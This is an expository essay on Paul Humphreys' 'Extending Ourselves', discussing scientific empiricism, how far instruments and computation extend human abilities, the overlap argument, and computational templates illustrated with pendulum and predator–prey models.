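# Paul Humphreys' "Extending Ourselves" (2004): computational science and empiricism

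## What does the book argue, and which kind of empiricism does it oppose?

Paul Humphreys' *Extending Ourselves* (2004) is a philosophy of science book about how computers have changed scientific method. Humphreys argues that computers extend human mathematical ability much as telescopes and microscopes extend the senses. If he is right, an account of scientific knowledge should not take unaided human abilities as its standard. He still accepts empiricism, the view that knowledge of the world rests on experience, but he wants a version that counts evidence from trustworthy instruments and computations as well as from the human senses. He calls this version scientific empiricism.

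Humphreys (1950–2022) studied logic and physics at Sussex, then statistics and philosophy at Stanford, and taught at the University of Virginia from 1978 to 2021. He worked on emergence (how wholes come to have properties their parts lack), probabilistic causality, scientific explanation and computer simulation, according to the University of Virginia's *Paul Humphreys (2022)*.

In *書評：Extending ourselves*, a review in Japanese, Ariga (有賀, 2009) thought this 182-page book was probably the first by a single author on its subject. The book opens with the enhancement of human abilities in general. Chapter 2 sets out scientific empiricism and includes the overlap argument, a case for trusting a method beyond the range where anyone can compare its results with trusted ones. The main idea of Chapter 3, on computational science, is the computational template, an equation or set of equations that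 scientists can solve in practice and reuse across different sciences. The chapter also defends selective realism, which is belief in particular parts of a model rather than the whole. Chapter 4 turns to simulation. Humphreys also uses the term epistemic opacity for processes where a person does not know all the steps that matter to justifying the result.

### Empiricism from Locke to van Fraassen

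John Locke argued in 1689 that all our ideas come from sensation or from the mind's reflection on its own operations, and that none are innate. George Berkeley took this further in 1710, arguing that if we have only perceptions, then talk of a material substance behind them is empty, and an apple is just a collection of perceived qualities. David Hume, a generation later, held that ideas are faint copies of impressions. When he looked for the impression behind the idea of a cause, he found one kind of event regularly following another, and a habit of expecting the second after the first.

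The logical empiricists, who flourished from the 1920s to the 1950s, moved the question from minds to language. They asked what gives a scientific sentence its meaning, and their early answer was the observations that would verify it. According to Dellsén's *Expanding the Empirical Realm* (2024), they distinguished between observational and theoretical terms. "Red" is a plausible example of an observational term and "electron" of a theoretical one. Theoretical terms had to get their meaning through links to observation. The programme ran into trouble, partly because the words people use to describe what they see already depend on theory. Some philosophers concluded that its failure also put an end to doubts about the literal truth of scientific theories.

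Bas van Fraassen revived those doubts in *The Scientific Image* (1980) without the theory of meaning. On his view, constructive empiricism, a sentence about electrons means what it appears to mean and is either true or false, but science does not aim to get such sentences right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains the view, science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", which roughly means that their claims about observable things and events are true. Someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and commits to working within it. A physicist can therefore design experiments with atomic theory and talk about electrons while staying agnostic about whether they exist.

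This view depends on what "observable" means. Van Fraassen's rough guide (1980, p. 16) is that a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. He does not offer this as a strict definition, and he accepts borderline cases as long as there are clear ones. The moons of Jupiter are clearly observable because a person who travelled close enough would see them with the naked eye, even though finding them from Earth takes a telescope. This follows from facts about the moons and about human eyes, whether or not anyone makes the trip. A microbe is unobservable because a person could not see one with the naked eye from anywhere.

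In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen (2001) describes a device built by the physicist Arthur Zajonc, in which light shines into a box without striking the walls or anything inside. Someone looking through the viewport sees only blackness until a lever moves an object into the beam and the object lights up. So people see illuminated things but never light itself. Van Fraassen's point is that someone could accept all the phenomena of illumination and still be agnostic about light as a thing. He also says that observation is perception, which people can do without instruments.

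Van Fraassen admits that believing a theory to be empirically adequate already goes well beyond the evidence, since empirical adequacy covers observable events that nobody has observed or ever will observe. But he argues that this is no reason to take the larger risk of believing the theory to be true, which also brings in metaphysical commitments (to laws of nature, for instance) that an empiricist would rather avoid.

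### What Humphreys objects to

Van Fraassen holds that human abilities set the limit on what is observable. He writes that the human organism is a kind of measuring apparatus, whose inherent limits a finished physics and biology would describe. The "able" in "observable" refers to these limits, "our limitations qua human beings" (1980, p. 17, quoted in Toon 2014, *Empiricism for cyborgs*).

Humphreys thinks science has outgrown those limitations. He counts "enlarging the range of our natural human abilities" among its most important achievements (pp. 3–4). He concludes that "scientific epistemology is no longer human epistemology" (p. 8), where epistemology means the theory of knowledge.

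Five years later, Humphreys extended the charge of human-centredness to most of the tradition. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009) cites book titles as evidence: Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Berkeley's *Principles of Human Knowledge*, Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (which he misremembers as a treatise of human knowledge) and Thomas Reid's *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*. He finds the followers of Descartes and Kant just as human-centred. The logical empiricists removed psychology from their logic, but most of them kept the senses as the final authority. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap tried to reconstruct scientific concepts from a set of basic elements. He allowed that these could be physical, but chose personal experiences. W. V. Quine and Thomas Kuhn, who developed two major alternatives to logical empiricism, started from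 communities of human scientists and speakers.

Humphreys allows some exceptions, including Karl Popper's "World 3", a realm of theories and arguments considered apart from anyone who knows them, but he finds it too abstract to help. In *Conceptual Sea Changes* (2010) he added that many traditional philosophical positions are poorly suited to dealing with how computation is reshaping the concepts of science.

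The survey is so broad that it conflates two complaints. Kuhn's philosophy is human-centred because it describes scientists, who have been human. Van Fraassen's is human-centred in a much stronger sense, because for him how much of an accepted theory one has to believe depends on what the human eye can see. The book's argument about evidence applies to van Fraassen and the older empiricists, but hardly to Kuhn.

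Van Fraassen would accept that his empiricism is "human-centred", so Humphreys has to show that this is a mistake. That is harder than it looks, because constructive empiricism is a doctrine about the aim of science, not about what any person should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a constructive empiricist could believe in electrons while holding that science does not require this belief. So Humphreys would not refute van Fraassen by showing that it is reasonable to believe in microbes. He needs the stronger claim that a science built on instruments and computers makes no sense if its goal is defined by what human senses can detect. The encyclopedia entry also cites a survey by Beebe and Dellsén (2020), who found scientists' attitudes largely in line with van Fraassen's account. This is some evidence against the claim that the account no longer fits science,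 though what scientists think about their aims is fairly weak evidence about what their methods require.

Toon separates the question of whether belief should stop at the observable from the question of whether using an instrument can count as observing. In chapter 2, Humphreys mostly disputes constructive empiricism's answer to the second question. According to Ariga, he holds that the boundary between the observable and the unobservable moves as instruments develop. Someone could accept this and still refuse to believe anything beyond the new boundary. It is therefore possible to agree with Humphreys about instruments and remain an empiricist, as he says he is.

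### Formulas and step-by-step solutions

The book is about extending people's mathematical abilities as well as their senses. Computational science extends mathematical abilities by using computers to get results from theories and models that people cannot work out themselves. It includes simulations, Monte Carlo methods (which estimate a quantity by drawing many random samples) and agent-based models (which follow rules for individual agents and have no overall equation). Humphreys dates the turning point to the mid-1940s, when researchers first ran Monte Carlo methods on electronic computers and John Mauchly suggested using ENIAC, an early electronic computer, for difference equations (which carry a quantity forward from one step to the next) as well as routine arithmetic.

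A pendulum shows what the machines are for. For small swings, the angle θ of a pendulum of length L obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the pendulum starts from rest at an angle θ₀, the solution is

θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t)

This is an analytic solution, an exact one written as a formula. Put in any time and the angle comes out.

A numerical solution gets there in steps. Take the present angle and angular speed, and use the equation to find how quickly the speed is changing. Pretend that both rates stay constant for a short interval Δt, write down the new angle and speed, and start again. With ω for the angular speed, the simplest such rule is

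θₙ₊₁ = θₙ + ωₙ Δt
ωₙ₊₁ = ωₙ − (g/L) θₙ Δt

Suppose the pendulum is one metre long and starts at 0.1 radians. The formula puts it at 0.0810 radians after a fifth of a second. Two steps of a tenth of a second give 0.0902, a poor approximation, while twenty steps of a hundredth give 0.0818. Smaller steps and more sophisticated rules reduce the error but require more arithmetic.

A single pendulum doesn't need this step-by-step calculation, because a formula gives its motion. Humphreys discusses the double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the first. It has no general formula, so people can solve its model only numerically. Anyone can do twenty steps of such a calculation with a pencil, but many scientific problems need more steps than any person or team could complete.

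### The argument in four steps

With both halves in place, the central argument of the book runs like this:

1. Instruments extend the human senses: they let people detect things and properties that unaided humans cannot. (See "Do scientific instruments extend what humans can observe?")
2. Computation extends human mathematical ability in a parallel way. (See "How does computation extend human mathematical ability?")
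3. Science now depends on both extensions, including computations that no human can follow in full. (See "Do computer simulations raise new philosophical problems?")
4. So unaided human ability cannot be the final standard of evidence in science. (See "How much of the book's argument holds up?")

Premise 2 is the unusual one because it groups computers with microscopes, which philosophers had already argued about for decades before 2004. In a passage that Ariga cites (p. 50), Humphreys compares the observable, the region into which humans have extended themselves with the senses, to the computable, the region into which they have extended themselves with mathematical representations. In his review of *Extending Ourselves*, Thagard agrees with one of the book's conclusions, that computational devices are the numerical analogues of empirical instruments. An obvious objection is that a microscope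 takes something in from the specimen, whereas a program that solves the pendulum equation takes in only the equation and some starting values. Whether the parallel holds despite this difference depends on what "extends" has to mean.

For premise 3, Humphreys distinguishes what is possible in principle from what is possible in practice. He argues that the physical sciences advance by finding mathematics that people can carry out. This is his answer to philosophers who treat a theory as a set of axioms and can therefore say that it already contains all its consequences, whether or not anyone can derive them. His example in the 2009 paper is chemistry. Quantum mechanics is the basic theory of the energy levels of molecules, but he wrote that calculating those levels from first principles was impossible for all but the smallest molecules. Chemists relied on layers of approximation, which they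 chose partly according to what a computer could handle. That seems enough to establish dependence, at least in chemistry.

Scientists' dependence on instruments and computers is not enough to establish step 4. A constructive empiricist can grant that scientists need detectors and supercomputers, and then point out that a human still reads the output. To reach his conclusion, Humphreys must add that a machine can have more authority than a person about what is true. He made this claim in 2009, writing that there now exist "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". But a human has to establish that a given machine has this authority. Humphreys called this the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities. Ariga asked why anyone should accept the picture of the world that instruments and computers deliver,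 and complained that Humphreys hardly answers this in the book.

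## Do scientific instruments extend what humans can observe?

Humphreys describes three ways an instrument can enhance a human ability. Extrapolation lets people detect more values of a property when they can already detect some, as telescopes and optical microscopes do for sight. Dellsén, who takes the idea from the book's opening pages (pp. 4ff.), notes that a person can measure an object to about half a millimetre with a ruler and to about a micrometre with a microscope. Conversion turns what one sense would pick up into a form that suits another, as when sonar turns sound into an image. Augmentation gives people access to properties they have no natural ability to detect. Dellsén suggests electron spin, ionizing radiation and magnetic fields as examples. One machine can combine several of these enhancements. A hospital ultrasound scanner, for example, uses sound too high for anyone to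 hear and displays the result as a picture.

Thagard reports that Humphreys regards instruments as detectors of properties, such as size and spin. One reason to see them this way is that an instrument responds to a property regardless of what has it. An X-ray image is pale wherever something absorbs the rays strongly, whether that is a rib or a swallowed coin. Another reason is that the same object can have some properties that people can sense and others that they can't. For example, people can see a bar magnet but not its magnetic field. So asking which of the magnet's properties people can detect, and with what, is more useful than asking whether the magnet is observable.

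Van Fraassen uses the word "observable" more loosely, applying it to more than a dozen kinds of thing, including objects, events, quantities and the course of nature, according to a list in Votsis's *Grounded empiricism* (2025). But his standard examples, moons and microbes, are objects. Humphreys' focus on properties has a drawback, because detecting a property isn't enough to identify what has it. A clicking Geiger counter indicates ionizing radiation, but identifying the particles responsible takes more theory.

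### The overlap argument

Why trust an instrument about something that nobody can check? Humphreys' answer is the overlap argument, which Ariga explains with X-rays. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Take an X-ray image of a bone, and look at the bone itself in dissection.
2. Compare the two. They match.
3. Conclude that X-ray images show bones correctly where people can make this comparison.
4. Go on trusting X-ray images where no dissection is possible.

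Step 4 is inductive, so agreement in the range where people have checked does not guarantee accuracy outside it. The step holds only if the image depends on the bone in the same way in both settings and the new setting adds no distortion. This is easy to believe for X-rays. Bone absorbs them largely because of its calcium, in a living patient just as in a corpse. Patients move and breathe, which can blur the picture, but radiologists know this and can allow for it.

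In his draft chapter *Experience Generalized* (2025), John Norton recalls learning as a teenager to recognise ammonia, chlorine and formaldehyde by smell. Later, as a junior engineer at an oil refinery, he took gas samples to a laboratory, where an analyst measured their composition with a gas chromatograph. A chemist can confirm by smell that a sample contains ammonia, but the refinery was testing for hydrogen, which has no smell. Any hydrogen left in the vessels when oxygen went in could have blown up the unit. Chemists can check the chromatograph by using it to measure a sample mixed with a known amount of hydrogen, so an instrument need not always be checked against a human sense.

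This step sometimes fails. Under the electron microscope, bacteria seemed to contain small pouches of membrane, which biologists named mesosomes. Votsis recounts that it took about two decades to dismiss them as artifacts, and that biologists settled the matter by preparing the samples with freeze-fracture instead of chemical fixation. The success of electron microscopes on other specimens could not show what the chemicals did to these ones. The overlap therefore has to cover the whole procedure, including how the specimen is prepared.

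This is why records matter. Boyd argues in *Evidence Enriched* that the evidence a theory must fit consists of results and information about how people collected and processed them. For a volcanic rock dated by its potassium and argon, this information includes where the sample came from, how the laboratory corrected for argon from the atmosphere, and the assumption that no other argon got in. Someone checking whether step 4 was safe in a particular case would look at these records.

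Step 3 is also less simple than it looks. Galileo thought the telescope corrected the eye, because stars look larger to the naked eye than they should, with a fringe of rays that the telescope removes. When the eye and the instrument disagree in the range where both work, comparing them isn't enough to show which is wrong, so Galileo needed other reasons to trust the telescope over the eye. This helps Humphreys, since it means the eye is not always the final standard, but it also means the argument needs more than a match between the two.

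The X-ray example also doesn't challenge van Fraassen's position, because a surgeon could expose the living patient's bone. That makes the bone observable in his sense, just as the moons of Jupiter are. The disagreement starts only when step 4 reaches things that nobody could perceive under any circumstances. Extrapolation begins from values that people can sense, but for electron spin there is no human reading to compare with, so the overlap has to be between one instrument and another. Scientists often calibrate new instruments against older ones, over the range where they already trust the older ones. Each calibration in such a chain repeats the inductive step, so the chain is no more reliable than its least reliable calibration.

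### Van Fraassen's microscope

Van Fraassen suggests that microscopes may be "engines of creation", which produce new images for theories to account for, rather than windows onto an invisible world, as people usually think. He compares these images to rainbows. Everyone can see and photograph a rainbow, but there is no coloured arch in the sky, and observers in different places locate it differently. He calls such things public hallucinations, though some of them do copy real objects. We know that the reflection of a tree in a lake copies the tree because we can turn round and look at the tree. Nobody can look at a microbe without an instrument, so van Fraassen stays agnostic about whether the image in the microscope copies anything.

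He stops at step 3. Some of his critics appeal to the experience of using a microscope. Paul Teller argued in 2001 that experienced users believe they are looking at the specimen itself, not an image of it. Van Fraassen answered that this impression would disappear if the microscope's image were projected onto a wall. That seems a fair answer, since an impression of directness is poor evidence of accuracy.

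Ian Hacking's example of the grid is harder to answer, and it is close to an overlap argument. A draftsman draws a large grid with a letter in each square. Technicians shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result, leaving a disc barely visible to the naked eye. The same letters appear under almost any kind of microscope. Hacking concludes that the microscope is accurate, because we made the grid to be that way. Van Fraassen replied that whether we succeeded in making it that way is in dispute, a reply that Votsis finds baffling. Since people can watch the letters shrink until they are too small to read, one could also ask whether the shrinking process stops working just where human eyesight fails. Van Fraassen doesn't have to say that it does, only that science can do its work without anyone believing that the process keeps working beyond that point. This position is consistent,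 but it makes the limit of belief seem to depend on human eyesight and have little to do with the evidence.

Van Fraassen is also flexible about where the limit of observation lies. In 2001 he remarked that "optical microscopes don't reveal all that much of the cosmos" and allowed that an empiricist might count what they show as observable. He cares that there is some line and that it is relevant to understanding science. So even if Humphreys is right about microscopes, that would not settle what to believe about things beyond the new line. Dellsén calls the position of the line a "free parameter" of constructive empiricism. On this reading, constructive empiricism does not imply any particular view of instruments, although van Fraassen has one.

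### What would justify trusting the instruments?

In his review, Ariga, then a doctoral student at Kyoto, found Humphreys' position rather naive. He could understand starting philosophy from the picture of the world that scientists now build with instruments and computers, but he thought the book gave no reason to accept that picture.

That is a little harsh, because the overlap argument is an attempt to give one. But the argument mostly describes how scientists extend their trust and does much less to explain why the extension is legitimate, which was Ariga's question. Thagard was easier to satisfy. He thinks that in his own field, cognitive science, it is reasonable to believe an instrument when several kinds of evidence fit together. His example is people who say they have no racial prejudice but whose reaction times and brain scans suggest otherwise. Ariga could still ask why evidence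 that fits together should be true.

Toon quotes Humphreys as someone who talks of instruments as extensions of our abilities, and tries to make that talk literal. He starts from the extended mind thesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, on which thinking can take place partly outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. They argue that the notebook is part of his mind. Behind this is their parity principle: if we would count a process as cognitive were it in the head, we should count it as cognitive outside the head as well. Toon's argument runs as follows:

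1. An instrument can detect some object that the unaided senses can't.
2. If the instrument were inside a Martian's head, we would count it as part of the Martian's perception.
3. By the parity principle, it is also part of the perception of a scientist who uses it.
4. So the object is observable.

Toon considers several objections. One is that microscopes form images by different physics from ordinary vision, but his argument requires only some kind of perception, not necessarily sight. Another is that Otto always has his notebook with him and trusts it automatically, whereas scientists leave their microscopes in the laboratory and sometimes doubt them. Toon answers that a Martian whose microscope eye worked only after a good meal, and who sometimes distrusted it, would still perceive microbes with it. He leaves open the objection that van Fraassen, who ties observability to a community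 of persons, could include people who use microscopes in that community but not the combination of a person and a microscope.

The extended mind thesis is controversial, but even if it is true, Toon's argument doesn't answer Ariga's question about what to believe, because it concerns what counts as observing. Premise 1 already assumes that the instrument detects the object. Moving the microscope into the Martian's head makes it part of perception but no more accurate, and even eyes can mislead.

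It also works best for instruments that people look through. In ptychography, which Norton describes, a microscope records a series of overlapping, blurry-looking images, and a computer works out a clear picture from them. He says that nobody sees that picture through the microscope in any sense, and he doesn't think this matters. He thinks experience has authority because a continuous physical process connects it to the thing in question, and a process without a sense organ can provide the same connection. But a rainbow is physically connected to sunlight and raindrops, and it still fools people about what is in the sky. Norton therefore adds that we must be able to interpret what the process delivers, which brings back the need for checks.

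Votsis doesn't cite Humphreys, but he comes closer to answering Ariga because he asks what makes the eye trustworthy. He answers that, under suitable conditions, the eye gives similar outputs for similar things and different outputs for different things within its range, and that these outputs help people predict the world and act in it. These criteria don't depend on biology, so the same test applies to instruments.

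Votsis applies this idea to electron microscopes. Images of thin slices of a chick embryo's cornea resembled one another, as images of the same tissue should, and each image distinguished the parts of a cell. In a study of kidney biopsies, electron microscopy was essential to the diagnosis or influenced it in about three quarters of cases. Votsis concludes that atoms are observable to us, but that the question is still open for dark matter, which physicists posit on theoretical grounds. Under his grounded empiricism, science should aim at theories that are right about whatever detectors of this kind can register.

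A constructive empiricist will object to the test of usefulness because a correct diagnosis shows only that a theory is right about which patients get better, and patients are observable. Votsis admits that nobody can compare outputs with things from outside their own mind, and he offers success as the best available sign of accuracy. He also argues from microscopes that work on different principles but produce matching images of the same specimen. The match could come from the instruments, the calibration, the preparation or the specimen. The instruments and preparations differ, and calibration can't make an instrument produce just any picture, so he concludes that the match comes from the specimen.

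Votsis presents this as simple elimination, so he doesn't have to infer that a claim is true because it is the best explanation, a form of inference that van Fraassen rejects. But the argument assumes that the match must have a source, and van Fraassen can decline to look for one beyond what people can observe. Still, people trust their eyes partly because what they see agrees with what they touch. If such agreement supports trust in the senses, it is hard to see why agreement between two microscopes should count for nothing. This is probably the best reply to Ariga that Humphreys could borrow. It gives instruments the same kind of support as the senses, although it won't persuade anyone who wants proof that either is reliable.

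### Could a better instrument spoil a good theory?

Dellsén uses Humphreys' distinction between extrapolation and augmentation for a different purpose, arguing that constructive empiricism gives scientists a reason to avoid better instruments. He models his argument on a story by Gideon Rosen. An archaeologist has a theory that fits every Etruscan urn found so far, and only she is allowed to dig the last unexplored site. If science aimed only to be right about what people actually observe, she could guarantee success by destroying the site. Constructive empiricism avoids this absurd result because it requires her theory to be right about the buried urns whether or not anyone digs them up.

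Suppose a theory of electromagnetism is right about everything people can observe. Engineers then build a device that lets people perceive magnetic fields as easily as they see light. If using the device counts as observing, the theory must also be right about the fields, and it may not be. If it isn't, a successful theory becomes unsuccessful, even though its account of the fields was just as wrong before. Other things being equal, a constructive empiricist would therefore have a reason not to build the device. Scientists show no such reluctance, and realists don't face this problem, because a new instrument can't make a true theory false.

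A constructive empiricist could reply that moving the line between observable and unobservable changes what science is, so that success before and after can't be compared, any more than success in two different games. Dellsén answers that a chess player who learns that stalemate will soon count as a win should prepare for the new rules, whether or not it is strictly the same game. The constructive empiricist could also give science the extra aim of making more things observable. A realist can explain why science would have that aim, since it helps to find the truth about everything, but Dellsén thinks a constructive empiricist can't. He is unsure whether the problem is fatal, and suggests that it might help to define success by what is observable at any time, past or future.

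Gava (2024), in a reply subtitled *No Threat to Constructive Empiricism*, mentions Humphreys only as the source of Dellsén's distinction. His main objection is that nobody knows that a theory is right about everything observable, so scientists have no known success to protect. He adds that realists face a similar oddity. A theory that physicists are testing might already be true, which would make a new collider a waste of money, but nobody takes that as a reason not to build one.

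This comparison isn't quite fair, since the realist in the example loses only money, while Dellsén's scientists lose the success itself. And people can have a reason to avoid a risk without knowing that they have anything to lose. But if the chance of holding a fully adequate theory is as tiny as Gava believes, that reason is too weak to affect what anyone does.

Gava's better point is that, on van Fraassen's own view, a microscope doesn't move the boundary between the observable and the unobservable. If a researcher puts a hornet's wing under one, the image is a new observable phenomenon, and a theory of hornet flight had to fit such images all along. If the microscope shows that the theory doesn't fit them, the theory was already failing before the instrument existed. Dellsén's argument is therefore strongest against constructive empiricists who have moved towards Humphreys' position and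 count looking through a microscope as observing.

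## How does computation extend human mathematical ability?

According to Ariga, Humphreys thinks that the available mathematics limits most scientific models. Computers extend mathematical ability by bringing more equations within reach.

Humphreys doesn't take the theory as his unit of analysis, because a theory alone doesn't show what scientists can do with it. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration, but nobody can calculate a motion from it without putting in a particular force. The resulting equation has an analytic solution for a gently swinging pendulum but not for a double pendulum, even though the theory is the same in both cases.

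The same equation can also appear in different theories. Humphreys argues that scientists usually build computational templates from general ingredients, such as conservation laws and mathematical approximations, rather than from one particular theory (pp. 90–91, cited by Ariga). He stresses the "enormous importance of a relatively small number of computational templates" (pp. 64 and 68). *Modelling as Indirect Representation* (Knuuttila and Loettgers, 2017) quotes this remark in its history of one such template, the Lotka–Volterra equations.

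### The parts of a computational model

A template becomes a model only when people add other things to it. Humphreys lists six components of a computational model (p. 103), which Lin (2022), in *Knowledge transfer, templates, and the spillovers*, explains one by one. The Lotka–Volterra equations can serve as an illustration. They describe x prey and y predators:

dx/dt = ax − bxy
dy/dt = −cy + dxy

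Left alone, the prey multiply at rate a and the predators die off at rate c. The xy terms stand for meetings between the two, which reduce the prey and feed the predators.

| Component | In the predator–prey example |
|---|---|
| Template | The two equations |
| Construction assumptions | Numbers vary continuously, all members of a species are alike, and the rate of meetings is proportional to xy |
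| Interpretation | x counts prey fish and y counts predatory fish |
| Initial justification | Reasons to expect the equations to work before testing them, such as the fact that the predators live on the prey |
| Correction set | Planned changes in case the results don't fit, such as a limit on the prey's food |
| Output representation | A list of numbers, or a graph |

With the illustrative values a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 1.5 and d = 0.075, the prey population x is steady when the predator population y is a/b = 10, and y is steady when x = c/d = 20. From any other starting point with both species present, the populations cycle. The prey multiply, then the predators multiply, and then the prey collapse and the predators starve.

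The mathematician Vito Volterra built the model to explain a finding by his son-in-law, the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona. D'Ancona had found an unusual increase in predatory fish in the Adriatic towards the end of the First World War, when the fighting hindered fishing. In the example, suppose that fishing removes both species at a rate of 0.3. Then a falls to 0.7 and c rises to 1.8, so the balance moves to 24 prey and 7 predators, which are also the average numbers over a full cycle. When the fishing stops, the averages return to 20 and 10, so predators make up more of the total, as D'Ancona found.

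The equations let the prey multiply without limit if nothing eats them, which is false. A modeller can correct this by replacing ax with ax(1 − x/K), where K is the number of prey that the food supply can support. With K = 100, the populations balance at 20 prey and 8 predators, and small swings around that balance now die out, each a little over half the size of the one before. Volterra also studied damped cases of this kind. He compared the damping to friction and thought these cases were closer to nature.

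Limiting the prey's food belongs to a correction set because the modeller knew from the start that unlimited food was a simplification, and so knew where to look when the results were wrong. Finding the right correction may not always be so easy. Lin reports an objection by Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan that a model can leave out too many factors to list, and that these factors can depend on one another. Even in this model, limiting the prey's food lowers the number of predators.

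### Checking the program

Humphreys applies the overlap argument to computation in section 4.3. Ariga describes it as a two-stage procedure in which scientists first check that a numerical method reproduces known analytic solutions, then use it on problems where they can get only numerical solutions.

For very small swings around the balance, the predator–prey equations reduce to the equation for a pendulum, and the period is 2π/√(ac), or about 5.13. A program that starts with 21 prey and 10 predators should therefore complete a cycle in about that time. No such simple formula exists for the much larger swing that starts with 20 prey and one predator. An accurate calculation gives a cycle of about 6.17, with the prey ranging from about 3 to 61 and the predators from 1 to 37. The formula for small swings gives a period about 17 per cent too short in this case.

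The check has to cover the right quantities. Suppose the program uses the simplest step-by-step rule, the one applied earlier to the pendulum, with steps of 0.1. For small swings it gives a period of about 5.16, which looks fine, so someone who compared only the periods would trust the program. But the swings grow by nearly half in each cycle, when they should stay the same size.

Mathematics also offers a check beyond the overlap. In any exact solution of the uncorrected equations, however large the swings, the quantity

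d·x − c ln x + b·y − a ln y

never changes. If it drifts while the program runs, the program has made an error, even though nobody has a formula for the populations themselves. So trust in the large swings doesn't have to depend only on induction from the small ones. In this respect the overlap argument works better for computation than it does for X-rays.

In another respect, checking a program against a formula establishes less than checking an X-ray image against a dissected bone, because it tests the program only against mathematics and not against the world. A program can solve the equations perfectly even when they describe the fish wrongly. In the large swing, the prey fall to about 3. If each unit is one animal, a couple of unlucky deaths could wipe them out, but the equations never allow either population to reach zero. The program therefore solves the equations accurately in a range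 where one of the construction assumptions fails. Humphreys also needs some reason to believe the model before he can count the program's output as evidence about the world.

### Which parts of a model should anyone believe?

His answer is selective realism, which depends on how people build templates. Humphreys criticises what he calls the "no-ownership perspective" (p. 70), which treats templates as ready-made. The people who construct a template know which parts they included because they think the system is really like that, and which they included to make the mathematics manageable. Volterra, for example, thought that predators ate prey, but not that the number of fish could be a fraction. A philosopher who looks only at the finished equations misses this information, so, as Humphreys argued in *Computational Models* (2002), nobody can tell from a theory alone what its users believe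 to exist.

Selective realists differ from instrumentalists, who treat models as useful devices and take no view on whether they are true. Houkes and Zwart (2019) point out in *Transfer and templates in scientific modeling* that Humphreys' modeller believes some parts of the model are true and others are false.

Ariga thought that Humphreys hadn't defended this position well enough. The difficulty is that a modeller may have a bad reason for including something. Volterra borrowed his rule for how often predators meet prey from the physics of gases, where the rate of collisions depends on the product of the densities. Biologists objected that predators, unlike gas particles, get better at hunting. Knowing where the rule came from helps people see what to test, but it doesn't show that the rule is right.

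Corrections provide better support. If a modeller measures how much food the prey have, puts that limit into the equations and gets a better fit, this is some reason to think the limit matters in the sea. Van Fraassen could agree, since fish and their food are observable. But if physicists corrected a model of electrons in the same way, he could say they had only improved its fit with what people observe. A realist can use selective realism to decide which parts of a model to believe, but it doesn't give anyone much reason to become a realist.

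### One template in several sciences

Alfred Lotka, who worked in chemistry, biology and statistics, reached the same equations before Volterra and in a different way. According to Knuuttila and Loettgers, he began with a very general equation, modelled on chemical reactions, for systems whose parts affect one another's growth. In 1920 he published one paper applying the predator–prey equations to a biological system and another applying them to a chemical one.

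The same equations can describe chemical reactions and animal populations because the same assumptions can hold for both. Chemists often take the rate of a reaction to be proportional to the product of the concentrations, just as Volterra took the rate of meetings between predators and prey to be proportional to xy, the product of their numbers. A substance that makes copies of itself, and a second that makes copies of itself by consuming the first, would therefore rise and fall like prey and predators. Humphreys explains that one template can serve unrelated sciences because systems with nothing physical in common can each satisfy the assumptions needed to derive its equations.

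Lotka's route is awkward for selective realism, though. *Computational Templates, Neural Network Dynamics, and Symbolic Logic* (Lappi, 2007) quotes Humphreys as writing that the language of a template is "interpreted at the outset". But Lotka started with no particular animals or chemicals in mind, so he couldn't use the way he built the equations to decide which parts to believe about fish. Humphreys can reply that a template with a new interpretation is a new model, as he said in 2002. Then people have to decide what to believe each time they apply the template.

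Knuuttila draws a more radical conclusion from the same practice. If scientists borrow equations mainly because they can solve them, she argues, then models are tools for learning, and people shouldn't judge them mainly by how well they represent something. Houkes and Zwart disagree. They examine a close relative of the predator–prey equations that describes two species competing for the same resources, and that researchers have used to study how new technologies replace old ones, such as ballpoint pens replacing fountain pens. Some researchers matched the biology item by item, with the size of the market in place of the food supply. Others started from economic mechanisms and moved further from the biology, but both groups wanted to represent what happens in markets.

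Houkes and Zwart also show that solvable equations aren't enough for a template to spread to other fields. They write that the Nambu–Goldstone model's equations are as tractable as Lotka and Volterra's, but that nobody uses them outside quantum field theory. For that, scientists must also want the kind of result the equations give.

In 2019 Humphreys went further and argued that people who borrow a template don't need to know how others used it before. They only have to check its construction assumptions in their own field. Lin describes a test of this by Seamus Bradley and Karim Thébault, who looked at gas models that economists have used for the distribution of wealth. In physics, molecules exchange energy when they collide in pairs, and experiments suggest that this is a reasonable simplification. It is much less obvious that people exchange money in a similar way. Bradley and Thébault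 agree with Humphreys that borrowers must justify each assumption again, but they think borrowers have to understand how the template was used before to find all the assumptions.

Lin's own example is the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks grammars by their complexity. Its development in linguistics fits Humphreys' account. But Lin argues that its later use in computer science and cognitive biology involved a "spillover", where a claim in one field can't be justified without a result that researchers in another field got from the same mathematics. Checking the assumptions in one's own field is then not enough. Lin concludes that scientists shouldn't avoid relying on other fields in this way, because they might then leave some questions unanswered indefinitely. This seems right, and it limits Humphreys' 2019 claim. It is less of a problem for the book's claim that templates organise much of science,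 since a spillover is another way a shared template connects different fields.

### When is a computation a simulation?

In 1990 Humphreys defined computer simulation as any use of a computer to explore mathematical models that people can't solve analytically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026). The book has a more demanding definition (p. 110). A system S provides a core simulation of an object or process B when:

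1. S is a concrete computing device.
2. Through a process that takes time, S produces solutions to a computational model.
3. The model "correctly represents B, either dynamically or statically".

The third condition is worded here as Humphreys himself quoted it in 2009. The encyclopedia prints "statistically", which loses the contrast between what changes and what doesn't. If the model also correctly represents the structure of a real system R, S provides a core simulation of R with respect to B. Suppose that fish numbers rise and fall just as the predator–prey program predicts, but only because of the weather. The program would then simulate the behaviour of the fish populations but not the system that produces it.

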